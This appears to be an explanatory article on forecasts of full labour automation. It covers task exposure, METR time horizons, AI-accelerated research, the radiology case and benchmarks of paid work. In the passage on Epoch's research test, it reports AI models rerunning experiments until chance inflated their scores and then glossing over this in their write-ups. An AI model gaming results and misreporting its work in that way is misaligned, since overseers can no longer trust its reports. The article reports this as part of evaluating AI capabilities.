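# How credible forecasts of full automation of work are, and whether believing them changes what powerful people do

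## What full automation of work means, and the two questions about it

Full automation of work, or full automation of labour, is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and employers use them to do so. No economy has come near it. Machines have taken over some kinds of work since the Industrial Revolution, but new kinds have kept appearing. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Some technology executives and researchers now expect this pattern to end, because artificial intelligence (AI) may learn the new work as readily as the old. Others think full automation will take many decades, or that there will always be some work worth paying people to do. Employers, governments and AI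 companies already take the forecast into account when they make decisions.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, and a job is a set of tasks. For example, the core tasks that Irvine Valley College lists for radiologists include interpreting MRI, CT and ultrasound images, as well as taking patients' histories, writing reports, explaining results to other doctors and to families, and counselling patients. O*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 29-1224.00 — Radiologists*, from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, adds hands-on work such as treating bleeding or oversedation during a procedure.

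Radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading images. In the autumn of 2012 a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals. They spent 36.4% of their clinical time interpreting images and 43.8% on other tasks, such as quality assurance and image-guided procedures, Health Imaging reported. If software had done all the reading instantly and without error, the other 63.6% of their time would still have been needed, so each could have handled at most about 57% more patients (1 ÷ 0.636 ≈ 1.57). Economists call a task that still needs a person a bottleneck task, because it limits the gain from automating the rest.

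The standard economic model of automation works at this level. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that a firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper, but needs all the tasks done to get a finished product. A car factory that welds perfectly still can't sell a car until someone fits the brakes. The bundle of tasks also changes over time. Radiologists have moved from reading film towards planning interventions, and technology creates tasks that nobody did before.

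Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. The usual test, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at the same quality. By that test, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. This is not a forecast of job losses. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), which builds a newer index on the same test, states that exposure is neither displacement nor adoption.

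They also found that the count of exposed workers depends heavily on how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with extra software or the ability to interpret images, a choice that no data can settle. Suppose that reading scans is a task of this kind and the only exposed part of a radiologist's work. An index weighted by time would then score the job at 0, 0.18 or 0.36, depending on whether such tasks get no credit, half or full credit. On the 2023 ratings, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above one half ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, depending on this choice.

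A list of tasks may also misdescribe the job. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that such lists leave out judgement, working relationships and knowledge that people cannot put into words. For example, a surgeon may ring one particular radiologist because she trusts his judgement. Eloundou and colleagues had already acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if most work does not really divide into tasks. It seems safest to read an exposure score as a rough guide to where AI might matter.

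### Diffusion, AGI and full automation

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use across the economy, can be slow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite studies of American manufacturing in which productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The report separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it widely; its effects become measurable in the economy. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, and economists mostly forecast the effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until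 2045 may therefore both be right.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test. The system must be commercially available, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that passed the test at close to that cost would count as AGI, but a hospital would lose money by using it to replace a radiologist's desk work. The radiologist would also still have to do the physical work, such as inserting needles and catheters.

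Full automation of labour includes physical work too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and defined it as the point at which, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to exclude roles in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Under this definition, labour could be fully automatable before machines actually do the work. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe the survey's term as requiring economic deployment, which its wording rules out.

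Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change forecasts of full automation. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The questions sound nearly identical, but the dates by which the two groups gave a 50% chance were about seventy years apart. The researchers could not explain the gap, though one of their guesses is that some respondents considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it.

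### Four claims that people run together

The most limited claim is that AI can do many tasks. Good image-reading software is evidence for this claim in radiology, but that alone doesn't show how many radiologists a hospital will employ.

The claim that AI will remove many jobs is about employment, and it does not require anything like AGI. Tawil gives the example of replacing four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. The mechanised loom, a far simpler machine than any computer, put many thousands of hand weavers out of work. AI could also do a large part of a job while employment in that job grows, if lower prices bring in enough extra customers.

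A bolder claim is that AI will do all cognitive work. This would include the radiologist's work of reading scans, writing reports and advising other doctors, but not performing procedures or most of what an electrician does.

Full automation means only the claim that machines will do all work, including physical work, which would require capable, cheap robots as well as capable software. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, a trial in which software matches specialists at reading mammograms is good evidence about that task, but weak evidence about jobs and almost no evidence about robots.

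### The steps a forecast needs

For full automation to arrive by a given date, several things must happen, and for every occupation:

1. Capability: machines can do the work.
2. Reliability: they do it dependably enough that people need not check everything. Tawil notes that when a model is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check 100% of its output.
3. Cost: they do it for less than a worker's wage.
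4. Adoption: employers reorganise around them, which for a hospital means new procedures, licensing rules and an answer to the question of who is liable for a missed tumour.
5. No new work left for people: whatever former radiologists and everybody else might turn to next, machines do that better and more cheaply as well.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With these numbers, someone who thinks each step is likely should still think it unlikely that all five will happen.

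In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would be doing nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. Their estimate was 0.4%. They put the chance of cheap, good robots at 60%, and the chance of running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person at 16%, the lowest of the ten. Other steps covered chip production, regulation, war, pandemics and depressions. They admitted that a method of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that theirs was fair.

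The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to clear six hurdles and had a 50% chance at each. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who clears four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster had assumed, so his odds of clearing the other two should be higher as well.

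The steps towards full automation depend on each other in a similar way. If AI could do every occupation's tasks reliably, it could probably also help to design cheaper chips and write the software needed to use it in a hospital. If capability stays at 80% but each later step rises to 95% for that reason, the chance of all five is 65%, about double the first answer. If the five figures of 80% were instead estimated without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Dependence can also lower the odds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that war and heavy regulation would become more likely as AGI came closer.

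A chain can also leave out alternative routes. Hospitals might adopt AI slowly, while new firms built around it take their patients. If each route had an independent 60% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 84%. Forecasters can abuse this too, by listing many unlikely routes. Eight independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 57% chance that at least one succeeds. Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can lower almost any forecast by listing more steps.

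Yudkowsky would drop the method altogether, which goes too far. He had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the prospects for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no serious alternative route. Businesses routinely multiply such steps to estimate what share of visitors will become customers, and Kaufman thinks they do much better that way than by guessing the total. He granted that it is hard to fully imagine a world where the early steps have already succeeded. For full automation, the chain works best as a checklist, because it exposes a forecast that rests on capability alone, but the final percentage deserves little trust.

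### Two questions, and who disagrees about what

One question about full automation is whether present evidence gives good reason to expect it, and by when. Another is how expecting it changes what employers, officials and AI companies do. Answering one question does not answer the other, as some hypothetical cases show.

| | Believers act well | Believers act badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The forecast comes true** | A government prepares income support before wages fall | A hospital dismisses its radiologists years before the software is ready |
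| **The forecast proves wrong** | A ministry improves its job statistics and retraining schemes, which are useful anyway | Medical schools stop training radiologists, and scans pile up unread |

The argument that the belief does harm whether or not it is true is a claim about the right-hand column. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to expect variety along each row. Two people who accept the same forecast can still decide differently because, for example, a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation in different ways. The rows and columns are connected in one way, since a forecast can be partly self-fulfilling if people who believe it invest heavily in making it happen.

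On credibility, Tawil sorts the participants into three camps by their answers to two questions: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly it will create new jobs. The alarmed, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to reach that point within five to ten years and to create few new jobs. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect it to take more than ten years and job creation to be moderate. The excited disagree about the speed of AI but think job creation will be strong, or at least could be. The investor Marc Andreessen is confident of it, while the economist David Autor calls it possible if institutions steer AI well. Tawil adds that more than one camp could be right at different times, for instance if slow adoption gives way to sudden change after a research breakthrough.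 Most of the alarmed do not predict full automation within the next decade. Their main forecast is about white-collar work, and as Tawil describes it, construction workers, therapists and judges are probably safe for the immediate future.

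## The case that full automation is near

The best-known predictions come from people who run or founded technology companies, but few are of full automation. Elon Musk's comes close. In the autumn of 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that technology would bring "generally sustainable abundance", and he has suggested that work will become optional, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI leaders suggest ‘optional’ work on horizon* (2025). Work can be optional for everybody only if machines can produce what people need without them. At an investment forum that November, Musk guessed that optional work was ten to twenty years away. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon in February 2025 that within a decade the world would not need people "for most things", though he expected them to keep some activities, such as baseball, for themselves.

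Dario Amodei's forecast is much narrower. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20%. Even at 20%, four out of five people in the labour force would have work. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate white-collar tasks, including accounting and legal work, within 12 to 18 months (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*).

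Only the start-up Mechanize has made full automation its business. In *Technocalvinism*, a critical essay for the Cosmos Institute, Drago (2025) quotes the company's aim as "the full automation of the economy".

| Who and when | Forecast | Date given | Full automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, February 2025 | People not needed "for most things" | About ten years | Nearly |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | One to five years | No |
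| Mechanize, 2025 | Machines will do virtually all human jobs | None | Yes |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, autumn 2025 | AI will make most jobs "not real work" | None | No, since people would still have jobs |
| Musk, autumn 2025 | Work becomes optional | Ten to twenty years | Yes, in effect |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will do most white-collar tasks | 12 to 18 months | No |

None of these statements came with a probability.

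### What Altman and Suleyman took back

Altman and Suleyman both softened their positions in mid-2026. In a May video interview for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". The remark concerns only the pace of job losses so far, not what AI will be able to do or what will happen to jobs later.

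Suleyman said on a podcast in June that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace their roles. His February statement was also about tasks, though Mousicos presents the June one as a reversal. Suleyman withdrew what most people had taken the February statement to mean, that accountants and lawyers would soon be out of work, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the claim about tasks or its deadline, which falls between February and August 2027. The two statements are still hard to reconcile, because a worker doesn't need help with a task that AI does entirely.

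Mousicos also lists Amodei among those who backtracked in May, but gives no quotation and wrongly describes the original forecast as covering all white-collar jobs.

These retreats were about employment, but the researchers who expect rapid change argue mainly from what AI can do. Many of them moved in the opposite direction over the rest of 2026.

### Longer and harder tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the measure of progress that forecasters use most and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the time a person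 needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons for higher success rates are shorter. With β = 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

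METR (2026) reported that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, closer to the pace of recent years. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

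Forecasters care so much about the slope of the line because it can shift the projected date by years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is between seven and eight doublings from 12 hours. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months, or in mid-2028 if it doubles every four.

The starting point is uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The growth rate looks more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling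 time never changed by more than 10%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the growth rate as well, but this possibility remains untested.

Progress in mathematics shows the same trend more vividly. Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

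It is less clear how far such results carry over to ordinary work. A computer can check whether a proof is right, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems with automatic marking. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks come mostly from software, have clear measures of success, and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

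Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between the extrapolated trend and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The central estimates for real research work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Comparing the same models on both sides reduced the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold. The 26.7 hours was converted from a general index of AI ability, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, but an error of a few doublings would not close the gap.

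Tests of whole office tasks fall somewhere in between. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models scored 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier trial. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard for employees. The trend therefore gives good reason to expect much more capable AI, but the date when the trend line reaches a working year is a poor guide to when AI could do a job for a year.

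### AI that speeds up AI research

The shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop rather than on the old trend continuing. In this loop, AI does AI research and produces better AI, which speeds up the next round. These forecasts require each improvement to come faster than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes 12 months. If every later doubling takes 30% less time than the last, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take a little over three years. If every doubling takes 10% longer than the last because the easy ideas run out, the same gain takes 16 years.

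There is good evidence that AI already speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using the newer of two Claude models needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this result more convincing than a company's own account, but the trial tested only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

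METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed more minds than any other study. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

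The figure of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI gives a 1.7-fold speed-up. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65%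 chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

They reached 2027 by several routes:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
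- Keeping only those runs of the group's older computer model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a lower estimate for May 2026.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of these routes use data from the same company. The last route also relies on a model that less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive version, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. That miss suggests the model was flawed, and selecting the few runs that fit does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

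The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted, as one would expect if the forecasters respond to evidence. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

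Patel changed position just as abruptly. On the Limitless Podcast he had once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that what AI does well in mathematics is just what AI research needs. Mathematicians value a new theory more than a long list of solved conjectures because they want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and can test each one by running it. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One researcher has argued that people could have invented it two years sooner by combining existing ideas.

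In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called the idea that current models are nearly able to replace office workers "totally wrong", because the models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He expects automated research to supply those abilities, so his forecast for 2030 depends almost entirely on the feedback loop.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will go that far. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree over whether better AI researchers can keep making big gains with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks there is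 too little evidence to expect this, while Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear soon after AI takes over the research.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is within the careers of most people now starting work. His expectations also seem to have moved closer, judging by the title of an earlier episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In that episode, he and Tamay Besiroglu, another of Mechanize's founders, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, in which simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as horsepower. Very clever AI would likewise be only one part of the transformation.

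Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI can carry a research project from idea to result, which is the missing piece of the loop. Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

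Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. They wrote in their notes that this would inflate the results, but barely mentioned the reruns in their write-ups. A person would have to check all such work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper did better but still did not match it. This suggests that both coming up with an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks.

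METR's findings and Epoch's are compatible, because a company can double its pace while people still choose the ideas and check the results. The loop that Patel and Kokotajlo expect requires AI to do both, and in Epoch's test it could not. But the test covered only one invention and did not use the latest models. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Epoch's result is strong evidence against the view that AI research was already close to automated in the autumn of 2026, but only moderate evidence against a forecast for late 2027.

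### From AI researchers to every occupation

Even if the loop works and AI comes to match the best experts, full automation would still require it to spread to billions of jobs. Forecasters think it could spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because AI workers can be copied. A hospital that needs another radiologist must find someone who has trained for more than a decade, whereas a company that has trained one capable system can run as many copies as it has chips for. If one copy learns a new occupation, the company can pass the skill to all of them. Copies could therefore fill a new profession before many people had trained for it, which supports the hardest step in the forecast, that there will be no new work for people.

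The supply of copies of an AI system depends on chips and electricity, and the copies have the same faults. Two radiologists reading the same scan may catch each other's mistakes, but two copies of one system will often miss the same tumour.

The evidence is much thinner for physical work, which needs robots. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told the Washington Examiner that the optimistic picture leaves out who would power or maintain them. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. That would be progress, but rewiring an old house is much harder. Forecasters can reply that expert-level AI would design better robots, but someone would still have to build them. If factories made a million capable robots in one year and doubled their output every year after that, the total would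 not pass one billion until the tenth year.

The last part of the case is the financial reward. When Mechanize launched in April 2025, it estimated that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year in wages. A company that captured 1% of that would take in $600 billion a year, so investors have reason to fund attempts with a low chance of success. The reward explains why companies try so hard, but it is weak evidence that they will succeed, because it doesn't affect how hard the problem is. The $60 trillion figure also overstates what sellers of AI could earn, since competition would push prices towards the cost of running the machines.

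### Whether full automation is inevitable

Mechanize makes the bolder claim that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. In a blog post that Drago quotes at length, the company argued that societies discover technologies more than they choose them, and that invention follows quickly once the ingredients exist. By its estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. The company also cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had no contact for over 10,000 years yet both developed irrigation, currency, street grids and bureaucracies.

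Mechanize accepts that governments can restrain a technology when a good substitute exists, as with nuclear power, but argues that they fail when the technology offers an overwhelming advantage, as with nuclear weapons. It expects AI that replaces workers entirely to outcompete AI that only assists them in the long run, and concludes that somebody will build it.

Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes Mechanize's claim that its goal is inevitable, citing cases in which people did not converge on the same technology. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built excellent roads, but never used carts. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago also argues that people can change which technology wins. Decades of subsidy and research made renewable energy competitive with coal. Drago's other example is modern AI, since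 OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago adds that Mechanize has a motive for calling its goal inevitable, because it needs to recruit scarce engineers who might otherwise work on something else.

The examples refute the strong claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order regardless of their choices. They are weaker evidence against the claim about overwhelming advantage. Solar panels replaced coal only where they could compete on price, and AI that assists workers would likewise have to compete on price with AI that replaces them. Drago thinks it could, because workers threatened with replacement would pay for tools that keep them employable. That is possible, but nobody has shown that such tools would remain cheaper or better once machines could do the whole job.

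Mechanize could answer that wheels and good concrete reached everyone eventually. Drago considers this unfalsifiable, because no delay would count against it. For the same reason, it doesn't support any particular date. Mechanize also concedes that societies may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, and that AI will assist workers before it replaces them, so a person could accept its whole argument and still expect full automation in 2100.

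## The objection that forecasters confuse what AI can do with what it will replace

Many critics of the short forecasts accept most of the evidence about AI's abilities but object to using what AI has done in tests to predict what will happen to jobs. Such predictions can go wrong in several ways, and the best-documented example is one about radiologists.

### Radiology since 2016

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that Hinton compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the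 argument compelling. Software had just become very good at classifying images, and that seemed to be what radiologists did.

Ten years later the United States has about 10% more active radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Average pay rose 9% that year to $571,000. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

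The software did improve. CheXNet, a 2017 model, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. Their accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that weren't in the training data.

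Reading scans faster doesn't necessarily reduce the number of radiologists, either. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch to digital. Results came back in about half the time, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

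Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans without human help from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction. But the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors would order and who pays when software misses a tumour. He had no special knowledge of these. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had been referring only to image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify the advice, because hospitals would still need people for the rest of the job.

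Forecasters' better reply is that rules now protect radiologists more than the software's limits do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the US, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, TechSpot reported. Katz wants to cut costs and offered no trial as evidence. The rules have begun to change, however. In September a Berlin company, Vara, won European certification for software that clears some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). A reader of Mousa's article also pointed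 out that the study of how radiologists spend their time covered only hospital staff. Many radiologists now work from home and read images almost all day, so their jobs are more at risk.

Radiology shows that software can master a job's best-known task while employment in the job grows. But Gans goes too far in thinking that the profession's health should reassure everyone else because radiology looked like the easiest target. The software of the past decade did one narrow thing at a time, whereas today's forecasts are about systems that could also write the report and answer the surgeon's questions. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, draws a similar lesson from radiology but limits it to a world without AGI.

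A similar mistake affects exposure scores that count tasks instead of hours. By the usual count, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping records and planning treatment, are exposed to AI. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. Weighting by time lowers the scores of most occupations, which supports the critics, but it raises those of the most exposed occupations, where people spend long hours on analysis and writing.

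### Test scores and paid work

Forecasters often cite tests in which AI matches professionals. Mammography shows how such results can mislead. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms more accurately with detection software than without it. By 2010 clinics were using such software on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 community clinics, the seven that used the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts caught 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clean. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

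Current tests of AI on office work leave out parts of the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them. In February 2026 the best AI scored 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations; 30% on a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks; and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. A forecaster could make AI look nearly ready or nearly useless by choosing the test. In all three, the AI receives one written brief and hands in one result. It never has to find out what a client wants, fix a project that has been going off course for months or take responsibility for a mistake. Brand and Burnham think that even very high scores would mean people delegating and checking more, as programmers now do, and would not show that AI could do whole jobs.

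Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closest to ordinary paid work. It tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours on average. Human judges compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as equal or better. When the index launched, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A low score that is rising this fast gives critics little support. The current figure is probably higher, because the strongest models of late 2026 came after these tests.

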